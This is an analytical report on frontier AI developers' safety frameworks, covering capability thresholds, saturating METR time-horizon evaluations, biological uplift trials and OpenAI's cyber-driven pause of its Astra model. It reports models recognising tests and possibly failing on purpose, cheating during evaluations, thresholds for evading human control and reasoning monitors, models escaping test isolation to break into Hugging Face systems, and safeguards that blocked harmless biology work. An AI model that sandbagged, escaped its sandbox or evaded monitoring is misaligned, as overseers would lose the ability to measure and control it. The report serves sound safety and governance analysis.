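Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework introduced two levels for models that could undermine human control. The lower level covered models capable of evading basic oversight, and the higher one covered models that could do so even while someone monitored their written reasoning. In version 3.0, Google DeepMind called both levels illustrative and attached no conditions for accepting the risk. Version 3.1 brought back the lower level as a TCL with real requirements but dropped the higher one, so the framework no longer has a threshold for the point at which monitoring a model's reasoning stops working.

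### What the Tracked Capability Levels do

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) introduced TCLs, two so far, for risks that are significant but not severe. One covers help with CBRN attacks that could cause significant harm. The other covers models with enough stealth and situational awareness that the company cannot rule out that they would significantly undermine human control.

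When a model reaches a TCL, Google DeepMind assesses the risk that remains after safeguards and releases the model only if it finds that risk acceptable. For stealthy models, it repeats the assessment periodically and includes risky internal uses, such as automating AI research. A model that reaches a CCL also needs a safety case. TCLs don't require one, and they have no recommended security level.

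Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" a little below each CCL as early warnings. A TCL, by contrast, marks a smaller danger that needs its own safeguards. Version 3.1 lets the company update an alert threshold after a model has crossed it, provided that the risk is acceptable and the CCL is still distant. This makes sense if the threshold was too sensitive, but the staff who would have to respond to an alert can also decide that it came too early.

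### Security levels and the promise to stop

Version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had a scale of security levels from 0 to 4 but did not match them to critical capability levels (CCLs). The company's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) presented version 2.0 as a move to stronger security protocols. Version 2.0 adopted a scale from RAND, an American research institute, and recommended level 2 for weapons and cyberattack, level 3 for models that accelerate AI research and level 4 for models that fully automate it.

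Those recommendations stayed the same in version 3.0. In version 3.1, Google DeepMind raised the recommended security for weapons, cyberattack and manipulation to "Security Level 2+". This level adds protection against insiders and well-resourced attackers who do not work for a state, with measures such as background checks and a response team on duty around the clock. The recommendation for cyberattack is still well below those for AI research because the company expects automated defenses to limit the damage from a stolen model and thinks tighter security would hold back innovation too much.

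Google DeepMind's policy recommends the higher security standard for the whole field but lets the company accept less, although an outside summary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes the standard as a commitment. The policy's example of when less would be acceptable has also changed. In version 2.0, it was a model no more capable than widely available ones, provided those had not demonstrably contributed to severe risks. Since version 3.0, it has been a model no more capable than public ones with weaker security. A rival's poor security can now justify a lower level, whether or not the rival's model has been shown to contribute to severe risks.

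Google DeepMind's promise to stop also became less explicit. In version 1.0, if safeguards were not ready, it would "put on hold further deployment or development" or take other steps, such as writing more precise tests, to keep the model from crossing a CCL unprotected. In version 2.0, its response "may involve" a hold, and versions 3.0 and 3.1 do not mention one. They list conditions under which a risk is acceptable. Some of the security conditions apply to further development, which implies that a model that fails those conditions should not go forward.

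Google DeepMind also removed its testing schedule. It had aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning (additional training of an existing model). In version 2.0, the company said only that it would test regularly. Under version 3.1, it tests a new frontier model before the model's first release outside Google, and tests later versions if they improve enough to undermine its earlier conclusions.

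### One threshold through all four versions

The lower threshold for AI research shows how much a CCL can change while keeping its place in the framework.

In version 1.0, a model reached this level if it "could significantly accelerate AI research" at a leading laboratory when widely used. The example was a tripling of the pace of algorithmic progress (improvements in training methods rather than more computing power).

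In version 2.0, the threshold covered a model that "can or has been used" to speed up AI development enough to make AI progress substantially faster than in 2020–2024, for example twice as fast. This is not necessarily a lower bar than a threefold increase in algorithmic progress, because the two versions measured different things. Overall AI progress also depends on computing power and data, so tripling algorithmic progress might not even double the overall rate.

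Version 3.0 removed the example and the dates. The threshold now requires that a model "has been used" to accelerate AI development and that progress has substantially accelerated "from historical rates". Version 3.1 kept this wording.

The original definition covered what a model could do, so a company might have tested for it before using the model, whereas the current one describes something that has already happened. Google DeepMind can still respond earlier through its alert threshold, and it may use evidence about its own research speed as well as test scores. But outsiders would find it hard to dispute its conclusion, because the company has not said how large an acceleration counts as substantial or which years it would compare.

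### Other developers, and thresholds tied to a benchmark

Most other developers also describe their thresholds in words. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* bases them on whether a model would "substantially contribute" to carrying out a scenario that could end in catastrophe. Meta's first framework, from February 2025, based them on whether a model would uniquely enable such a scenario. The new wording is broader because a model can contribute substantially even if other tools could do the same job.

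Amazon's 2025 policy has a threshold for models that would help a non-expert to produce and use a CBRN weapon reliably. Amazon counts only help beyond what other public research and tools provide, so its baseline rises as those tools improve, unlike the fixed baselines of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Microsoft's 2025 policy uses general benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, as a first screen. Models near the frontier then get a deeper assessment for weapons, cyberattack and autonomy, which staff use to judge the level of risk.

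Few companies tie a threshold directly to a benchmark score, but Magic, a small company that builds coding models, did so in 2024. It promised that once its models exceeded 50% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, it would add full dangerous-capability tests and safeguards to its policy before much further development. By mid-2025, several leading models from other companies scored above 70%. A coding score is a poor measure of danger, but Magic used it only to decide when to start more serious work, and anyone could check it. This kind of trigger works only once, because after a company's models pass 50%, the score provides no further warning.

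xAI also used numbers in its policy of August 2025, but they limit how a model behaves rather than what it can do. The company aimed for its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions, such as those about biological weapons. It also aimed for them to lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models stay honest under pressure. Greater capability does not make such limits obsolete in the way that it did Magic's. The weakness is that a model can meet them on a fixed set of questions and still give in to a new jailbreak, and a limit of one half allows a great deal of lying.

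The larger companies use scores internally. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" in advance for its automated tests, but its staff make the final decision based on all the evidence. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) found no clear mapping between OpenAI's capability thresholds and particular tests or scores. It found a more quantitative baseline only for the Critical level for AI self-improvement. Keeping scores out of the policy lets a company replace a saturated test without revising the threshold. It also lets the company change how much a model must do to cross the threshold without changing the published text.

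### Where the companies agreed and where they parted

Between October 2024 and April 2025, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all stopped using autonomous replication as a full threshold. Anthropic thought the ability did not call for ASL-3 safeguards, and OpenAI thought the threat was not yet understood well enough. All three companies also allowed for comparisons with rivals in their policies, OpenAI by adding a competitor clause in 2025.

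OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, and Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework five months later. Google DeepMind called its approach exploratory, so the two companies may agree that the science is immature, but they disagree about whether that is a reason to wait before setting a threshold.

The developers also treated nuclear and radiological weapons differently. Google DeepMind added them to its policy in February 2025, OpenAI made them a research topic in April 2025, and Anthropic left them out of its policy in 2026.

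The companies also differ on whether to set lower thresholds. OpenAI removed its two lower levels and Anthropic dropped its lower threshold for AI research, while Google DeepMind added lower thresholds called TCLs. In May 2025, Anthropic expanded the kinds of insiders that its ASL-3 security standard doesn't require protection against. Google DeepMind strengthened its recommended protections against insiders in April 2026.

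## Why do the tests behind a threshold stop being informative?

Developers moved away from fixed tests partly because many of those tests were conclusive only while models were failing them.

### What a pass leaves open

Failing a rule-out test can show that a model is below a threshold, but passing does not show that it is above it. When a model passes for the first time, the developer therefore loses its argument that the model is safe and does not know whether it has crossed the threshold.

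A model can pass a test and still fall well short of the ability the test is meant to measure. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group. None met the group's standard for an employee, not even the two that lead its index of general capability. According to METR's *Notes*, software maintainers would reject about half of recent AI agents' code changes that pass the automatic checks of SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark.

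Saturation makes the problem worse with each new model. Once scores are near the maximum, they barely rise as the underlying ability grows, so a model could cross the real threshold without any visible change in its results. Anthropic calls the resulting uncertainty a "zone of ambiguity".

### Too few hard tasks

METR's work on time horizons shows in numbers how a test saturates. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take skilled humans. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. METR then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve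 crosses 50%.

To place that point accurately, METR needs many tasks that the model fails and many that it completes. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. By March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) described the set as nearly saturated. Cotra, who works at METR, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model had solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, which left few tasks that could show its limits.

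A threshold set anywhere between most of a working day and about eight working days would have fallen inside that interval, so the test could not have shown whether the model was above or below it. On May 8, METR added a notice to its results saying that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

When there are few tasks, each task and each choice in the analysis also has more influence on the result. METR (2026) found that fitting a different but reasonable curve could lower the time horizons of recent models by up to 35%. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks in an earlier set took between one and four hours, so one or two extra successes could noticeably lengthen a model's time horizon. Most of those tasks were cybersecurity contests and machine learning problems, which developers already train their models to do well. The essay does not accuse companies of training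 for METR's test in particular, but scores could rise faster than general ability even if they don't.

### People are slow and expensive to time

METR could add longer tasks, but someone has to do each one first. If two specialists each attempted 50 tasks of 32 hours, they would need 3,200 hours, or more than a year and a half of full-time work for one person. Some attempts would fail, and METR would have to pay others to try again. As Cotra notes, METR has therefore more often had to estimate the human times for its long tasks rather than measure them.

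*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis, tested how much the models' time horizons depend on these human times. Including the failed human attempts that METR's average leaves out raised the time horizons by 28% to 47%. A separate check assumed that the human times were all too high or all too low by about as much as individual testers differ from one another, which changed the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

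Even accurate times may differ from those of the professionals a developer wants to compare its model with. METR's testers start with no background on the task, like a new hire or a freelancer. METR thinks its figures probably overestimate how long the same work would take an expert who already knew the project.

### When a failure proves little

When a test is saturated, a developer learns less from a model passing it. Rule-out tests depend on the model failing, but a failure is weaker evidence that the model lacks a capability if elicitation was weak, as it was in some of Anthropic's tests before its 2024 review.

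METR tries to prevent weak elicitation by practicing on a small, separate set of tasks. Its staff choose the software that connects the model to its tools and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. After the main test, they check whether the model was allowed to process enough text to finish. They also look for runs where it cheated, which would make it seem more capable than it is.

Even careful testers have limited budgets, so if spending more improves a model's results, a model that fails a capability test has been shown to be safe only up to the budget the testers used. A well-funded attacker could spend more, and the price of the same performance may fall after the test. METR reports that in July 2026 Tom Cunningham surveyed ways of comparing AI agents whose performance changes with how much is spent on running them.

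Models may also recognize that they are in a test. In a note of November 16, 2026, METR describes work by Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor on 19 alignment tests, which examine how a model chooses to behave, and 36 capability tests. They found that recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds of test apart, often because a setting looked fake or a task looked like a trap. A model that knew its developer was measuring a dangerous ability could fail on purpose to avoid restrictions. The finding does not show that any model did so, but a developer that treats a model's failure as evidence that it lacks the ability now also needs evidence that the model was trying.

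### METR's November 2026 update

METR (2026) reported in February that most of the tasks behind its original time horizons took people eight hours or less, and that it would have to build new ones. It published results from a harder set on November 20. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with about seven months in METR's original estimate for models released from 2019 to 2025. Public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, up from about one hour in March 2025. Developers' unreleased models may be further ahead.

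Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added two kinds of tasks to the test: tasks it estimated would take people far longer than the old ones, and more open-ended tasks that call for judgment. METR still rated difficulty by how long people needed.

The new tasks let METR report figures above its old limit of 16 hours, but they make those figures harder to compare with earlier ones. In January, Cotra predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026. In March, after the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra raised the forecast to more than 100 hours on tasks like those in METR's set at the time. The November figure is much closer to the January forecast, but METR had changed the tasks by then, so it can't show which forecast was better.

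In METR's update, Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimization tasks. Once a model outperforms the people it is compared with, their results no longer show how much further it can go. Evaluators can look for harder problems, but they then need rarer experts to attempt them.

Models are weaker at work that a computer cannot score. In one of the new tasks, models designed tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people, as Newsroom America reports. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on such tasks too, but measuring the improvement takes experts' time, and experts may disagree about what counts as good work.

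These results matter for thresholds on automated AI research because research involves both kinds of work. Developers can train models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, but training them this way to choose promising research directions is much harder. Fast progress on checkable tasks could therefore make a model look closer to automating research than it is. Models' judgment is also improving, though, so it would be risky to assume that it will stay weak.

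Task length may also stop being a good measure of difficulty. Cotra argues that a team can usually split a year-long software project into pieces of a few weeks each, whereas a one-hour debugging problem is very hard to divide among several people. If so, agents that could reliably finish two-week tasks might make progress on projects of almost any size. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a large project well is itself a long task. A colleague at METR has suggested measuring how long a whole team would need instead.

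A September evaluation shows how an outside tester can work with few suitable tests. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than an earlier model, Fable 5.1, on tasks with checkable answers. It based this mainly on a single task (a version of a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible), Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with an Anthropic researcher. METR also thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but said it was uncertain. An evaluator in this position depends partly on information from the company whose model it is judging. METR had much more internal information for its later assessment of Anthropic's research speed.

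### How delay uses up the margin

A slow test can give an accurate answer about a model that is no longer the best one. Suppose time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months. By the end of a six-month study, the newest models would be able to complete tasks about 3.2 times (2^(6/3.6)) as long as the model in the study could.

Now suppose that a developer sets a threshold at 40-hour tasks and needs nine months to complete a study and build the safeguards. Time horizons grow by a factor of about 5.7 in nine months, so the early-warning level has to be near 7 hours (40 divided by 5.7). A level of 10 hours would be too late, even though it is only a quarter of the threshold. It is two doublings away, which would give the developer 7.2 months, almost two months too few.

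The table shows the early-warning level that the same 40-hour threshold would need under other assumptions.

| Time needed for study and safeguards | If time horizons double every 3.6 months | If they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 13 hours | 22 hours |
| 9 months | 7 hours | 16 hours |
| 12 months | 4 hours | 12 hours |

A developer relying on the older seven-month trend would have set its early-warning level at 16 hours to leave time for its nine months of work. At the faster rate, that level leaves less than five months. An early-warning level can therefore become too high because progress has sped up, even if the threshold and the safeguards stay the same.

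The example assumes smooth growth, but capabilities rise in steps as developers release new models. Cotra gives time horizons of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. A developer with a 7-hour level would have found Opus 4.5 below it and Opus 4.6 well above it. At the assumed rate, the developer would then have had a little over six months left instead of nine.

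It also assumes that the measurement is right. If the measured time horizon is too low by a factor of 2.3, as in ErnestScribbler's analysis, a model that scores 7 hours really has a time horizon of about 16 hours, and the developer again has less than five months. To allow for an error of that size, the developer would have to set the level at about 3 hours, which would probably cause many false alarms.

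Finally, the example treats equal multiples of task length as equal steps in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The relationship was more regular for longer tasks, but METR's task set at the time had none above 30 hours, so the stretch from 30 to 40 hours is an extrapolation. A model that can do tasks 3.2 times as long also isn't necessarily 3.2 times as dangerous, and the developer would still need a reason to think that the danger begins at 40-hour tasks.

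### The case for keeping fixed tests

Fixed tests give every model the same tasks, so they can be useful for comparing models even when the exact scores are doubtful. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation, while the time horizons changed much more. When METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, the long-run doubling time stayed at 196 days, although METR had not retested the oldest models. A developer can therefore learn from a test how quickly its safety margin is shrinking, even if the test is too imprecise to measure exactly how much margin is left.

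These tests are also quick to run once someone has built them. METR says that a time horizon evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, mostly because of setup, repairs and checking, although the roughly 1,000 runs could in theory finish in about a day. A developer can therefore repeat such a test for every important model, which it could not do with a months-long laboratory study. The test also remains informative for weaker models after the best ones have saturated it. A small model that fails with good elicitation is still probably below the threshold, so its developer can save the expensive studies for models that pass.

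The last advantage of a score is that it is hard to argue away. A company that wants to release a model has a reason to interpret unclear evidence favorably, and a limit published in advance, such as Magic's 50% trigger or the fixed numbers in Anthropic's first policy, leaves it less room to do so. If the company thinks the limit is wrong, it has to change it openly and explain why.

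## What happened when models passed the biological weapons tests?

Biology was the first field in which models passed the tests and developers had to decide how to respond. By early 2025, the tests ranged from cheap quizzes to uplift trials with human volunteers. Knowledge questions check whether a model knows the relevant biology. Troubleshooting questions describe a failed laboratory experiment and ask what to change, which takes practical know-how that textbooks often leave out. In planning tasks, a model works through a long process in which one missing step would ruin the result.

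Models first passed the tests that were cheap to run, such as the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of troubleshooting questions. Expert virologists averaged about 22% on questions in their own specialties, while OpenAI's o3 scored about 44% in April 2025. A developer could no longer argue that such a model lacked expert knowledge.

Anthropic used two cutoffs for its long planning tasks. A score below 50% suggested that the model lacked at least one essential ability, and a score above 80% meant that it could give significant help. A score between the two was inconclusive.

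Anthropic also ran an uplift trial before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It asked people to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and graders scored the plans. People with only the internet averaged 25%. Those who used Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model, averaged 42%, and those who used Opus 4 averaged 63%, about 2.5 times the internet-only average. Each group had only about ten people, so the averages were imprecise, and a good plan on paper is far from a weapon. But the result made it hard to argue that Opus 4 was safely below the threshold.

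### ASL-3 without a finding

Anthropic started preparing before it had such a model. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company's previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need ASL-3 safeguards, but that Anthropic expected each new model to be more likely to need them. The safeguards were therefore ready when Anthropic released Opus 4 on May 22. Eight days earlier, the company had narrowed the range of insiders that ASL-3 security had to stop.

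Anthropic called its use of ASL-3 safeguards for Opus 4 "precautionary and provisional" and said that it had not yet determined whether the model had passed the threshold. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, the policy required stronger safeguards unless the company had determined that a model was "sufficiently far below" the threshold. Anthropic could not show this for Opus 4, so the policy required ASL-3. It released Sonnet 4 at the same time under the weaker ASL-2 safeguards.

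In a discussion of the essay *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, one reader asked how a model that had reached ASL-3 differed from one that Anthropic only treated as if it had. For users there was no difference, since the same classifiers screened their conversations either way. But because Anthropic had not concluded that Opus 4 had reached ASL-3, it could relax the safeguards if further testing showed that the model was less capable than it had feared, and it had not told anyone that a model could help a novice build a weapon.

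### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind decided

OpenAI had warned early in 2025 that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. In July it released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, and treated it as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI said it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but had applied the safeguards for that level as a precaution.

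Google DeepMind followed in August with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of its model that reasons longer about each question. The company found that the model had enough technical knowledge of some stages of weapons development to reach the alert threshold below its Critical Capability Level (CCL) for these weapons. It added safeguards and kept testing whether the model had reached the CCL itself.

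In a little over ten weeks, three companies put stronger biological safeguards in place, though none had concluded that its model had crossed the threshold those safeguards were for. Each company described its position differently. Anthropic said it had failed to show that its model was safe, which was enough to require action under its policy. OpenAI said it lacked proof that its model was dangerous, and presented the safeguards as a choice. Google DeepMind said its model had reached a defined level, but a lower one than the other two companies were discussing. These statements don't show which model was the most dangerous, or whether one company would have classified another's model the same way.

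### What the laboratory trials found

While the companies were making these decisions, researchers were running a much larger test of whether models help beginners with laboratory work. Earlier hands-on studies had ten or fewer participants or were short. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial with 153 people who had very little laboratory experience. From June to August 2025, one randomly chosen group worked with the AI models of the time and the other with only the internet. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers registered their analysis plan before they learned who was in which group.

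Of the 77 people with AI models, 4 completed the workflow, compared with 5 of the 76 without them. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, and the largest gap was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%. None of these differences was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may therefore have slightly hindered beginners or more than doubled their chances. The trial is evidence against the idea that the models of mid-2025 could turn most beginners into competent virologists over one summer. But so few people finished in either group that it could not have detected a moderate effect on the whole workflow.

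*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a computer-based companion study, gave a much clearer result. Ten people without a scientific background answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. Another 47 people, who had scientific training and some programming experience but no background in biology, attempted longer computing tasks. Novices with AI models were about 4.2 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.6 to 6.9). They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models often did better alone than with a novice using them, so people who learned to use them well might gain more.

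One explanation for the gap between the two studies is tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire by doing laboratory work and find hard to write down. If biology depends heavily on it, a model that knows everything in print may still be little help to a beginner. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that developers have relied too much on this explanation. It cites a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive, and warns that safety assessments based on tacit knowledge may create a false sense of security. One man's success in chemistry does not show that beginners could succeed in virology, but it does point to a weakness in the trial, because volunteers with one summer are a poor guide to what a committed attacker could do in several years.

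The results also came late. The trial ended in August 2025, but its paper appeared in February 2026, by which time Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) notes that Anthropic's August 2026 assessment still cited a study of 2025 models, which found an uplift of 1.42 times. thezvi found this figure reassuring in itself but thought it measured the wrong thing, because AI speeds up almost all mental work and a modest speedup in biology is to be expected. In thezvi's view, the danger would come from a speedup of ten times or more, or from a model that let people do what they could not have done at all.

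### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic drew on this experience when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. It had supported an extensive wet-lab trial, in which people handle real biological materials, but the results were unclear. They left Anthropic in what it called a "zone of ambiguity", where it could not argue strongly that the risk was either low or high.

More testing would not necessarily have resolved this uncertainty, because the threshold goes beyond what either kind of test measured. It is about whether someone with a basic technical background could make and use a catastrophic weapon. The quick tests measured models' knowledge, which was clearly extensive, and the wet-lab trial measured what beginners could do with that knowledge in a few weeks.

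In its assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, Anthropic eventually judged the threshold for known weapons "likely crossed", according to the summary *CB Threat Models*. The model could save even experts substantial time and was good at combining knowledge from different fields. Anthropic had tested it with expert red teaming, in which specialists probe a model for dangerous help, with two kinds of uplift trial and with automated tests, and did not base its judgment on any single score. The judgment changed little in practice because the safeguards it called for had been in place since Opus 4.

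### The threshold for new weapons

Anthropic added the second biological threshold in version 2.1 of its policy, in March 2025, and has since rewritten it twice.

| Version | What a model must be able to do |
|---|---|
| 2.1 (March 2025) | Substantially increase the ability of a moderately resourced state program to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | Significantly help threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, make and use chemical or biological weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19 |
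| 3.3 (May 2026) | "Functionally substitute" for the scarce experts who are now the main barrier to developing new weapons, so that a well-resourced team could go from design to use without recruiting one |

Version 3.0 also limited the threshold for known weapons to those with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

The footnotes in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which keeps the May wording, make the definition more exact. Under them, the team has millions of dollars and help from people with recent doctorates from leading programs, and the experts number perhaps a few hundred worldwide. The baseline for comparison is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The weapon must be able to cause an event at least comparable to COVID-19.

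That last condition is looser than the February wording, which required damage far beyond COVID-19, but the required ability is much harder to reach. A model that saved an expert team years of work might have met the February threshold by giving significant help. Under the May wording, a model must make the leading specialist unnecessary at every stage from design to use.

Anthropic said the new wording better matched the threat it was worried about. There is a reasonable case for this, since almost any good research assistant could significantly help a team of experts, and the old threshold might therefore have caught models that did not help with the hardest part of the work. thezvi accepted that replacing scarce experts was a sensible main scenario but worried about considering only that one. A model could also make an attack possible in other ways, for example by letting a team with several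 mediocre specialists do without a brilliant one.

### Where the August 2026 report placed Anthropic's models

In the August report, Anthropic treated its models as having crossed the threshold for known weapons but not the one for new weapons, according to a news story carried by Webull. It rated both risks as low, with substantial uncertainty about the second. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic thought its models might provide significant uplift to the relevant threat actors, but still placed them below the new threshold. This makes the May revision look more important, because under the February wording, which covered models that could significantly help such people, that admission would have come close to conceding that the threshold had been crossed.

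The report covered Claude Mythos 5 and a somewhat stronger internal model, called Model 2, that Anthropic did not plan to release. Anthropic had not run its full set of pre-release tests on Model 2. The Next Web also reports that Anthropic disclosed that its biological classifiers had not screened contractors' conversations for eleven months, and that it raised its February risk rating from very low to low.

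The rating for new weapons depended on much more than the models' abilities. As thezvi describes it, Anthropic put the chance that any one threat actor would try to develop such a weapon at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt would succeed at 1% to 10%, and the chance that a finished weapon would be used, deliberately or by accident, at 5% to 20% per decade. Multiplying these gives a risk of 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 500 for each actor. Anthropic's overall range was about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which would fit roughly ten such actors, and its top is 400 times its bottom. thezvi thought several figures were too low, especially the chance of accidental release. A capability test can help estimate only the chance of success, so even a perfect test would leave a 40-fold range.

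The tests for the second threshold were also limited. Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview listed several automated tests relevant to known weapons, but only one relevant to new weapons. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique of a later model's assessment, says the most recent automated test for new weapons dated from May 2026. The reviewers asked Anthropic to develop new tests with third parties, run larger studies with people and commission independent risk assessments.

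With Opus 4, gaps in the evidence led to more protection, but since version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic has had to state only whether it believes a model has crossed a threshold. gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 Gap Shows Biorisk* argues that gaps in measurement now push the answer toward "not crossed", because nobody has a result showing that the model crossed the threshold.

Anthropic has so far remained cautious in practice. gentic.news reports that Anthropic introduced safeguards for both thresholds with Mythos 5, although it had concluded that the model met only the first. When it released Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic kept Fable 5's biological safeguards and said it held its judgment about new weapons "with some uncertainty", although its policy no longer required it to act on that uncertainty.

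### What acting early achieved

The precautionary trigger served its main purpose, because Anthropic had ASL-3 safeguards in place eleven months before it judged that a model had probably crossed the threshold for known weapons. If Anthropic had waited for the wet-lab trial, it would have released several stronger models without those safeguards, and the trial's result was largely inconclusive. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also acted as a precaution, which protected their users and everyone else while no one could say how much the models helped with making biological weapons.

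The precautions also hindered scientists with legitimate questions. In August 2026, Anthropic changed its biology safeguards on Fable 5 to reduce false alarms, and they then blocked about 85% fewer requests (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). The model still refused riskier work in fields such as virology and toxicology. A cut that large suggests that most of the earlier blocks had stopped harmless work. No one has measured how many attacks the safeguards prevented, if any, so it is difficult to say whether blocking that work was justified.

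The trigger was much weaker as a way to persuade others. Being unable to rule out the danger was enough for Anthropic to justify its own safeguards, but the company acknowledged that this made "a weak external case" for action across the industry. A skeptical official could have pointed to the wet-lab trial, in which people with AI models completed the workflow no more often than people without them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind did act, but they already had their own policies and worrying test results, and a developer with neither had little reason to do the same.

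Acting early is also easier when the safeguards are practical to put in place, as ASL-3 was. To guard against new weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers protect their models even from well-resourced attackers, probably with security at about level 4 on RAND's scale. In August 2026, as thezvi points out, Anthropic was still protecting its model weights to the ASL-3 standard, which does not cover attacks by states. If a test had shown then that a model could replace the scarce experts, the company could not have adopted the recommended security as a precaution, because it had not built it yet.

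## What did OpenAI do when a model neared its highest cyber threshold?

In August 2026, OpenAI's tests suggested that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattack. The company had never specified what safeguards that level required.

### What High and Critical require

Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a model reaches the High threshold in cybersecurity if it removes the bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. The main fear is that familiar kinds of attack could become too cheap and frequent for defenders to keep up.

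A model reaches Critical if it can exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or carry out a new kind of attack when given only a general goal. One person with such a model might be able to break into military or industrial systems, or into OpenAI itself.

At its High threshold, OpenAI requires strong security, protections against misuse before release, and protections against a misaligned model before large-scale use inside the company. At Critical, it also requires sufficient safeguards during development, even for a model it never plans to release. A model that can break into well-defended systems is dangerous as soon as it exists, because an employee or intruder could misuse it, or it could do damage on its own during a test.

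### The warning of August 7

In February 2026, the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. Its release drew an allegation that OpenAI had not followed its own framework. GPT-5.4 followed on March 5 as the first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cyber capability, according to AI Productivity's *GPT-5.4 System Card*. OpenAI also rated GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra, as High.

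OpenAI was already tightening its security when the first worrying results for Astra came in. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that some of the company's models, not including Astra, had got past the controls meant to isolate them during internal cyber tests and broken into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical capability, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It paused any internal work with Astra that fell short of stricter security requirements, began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, and planned tests with government agencies and outside safety organizations. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*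 (2026) suggested that this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing work on its own model because of cyber concerns.

### What OpenAI slowed and what it added

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, reports that the company had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. At that point, OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned run, and a significant number of other Astra workloads were waiting to move to more secure systems, with priority given to safety and alignment research. OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28 but was still holding back some smaller experiments on September 1.

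The new security rules required stronger isolation for any work that ran code written by a model. OpenAI also separated risky work from the internet so that one compromised service would not be enough to open a path out.

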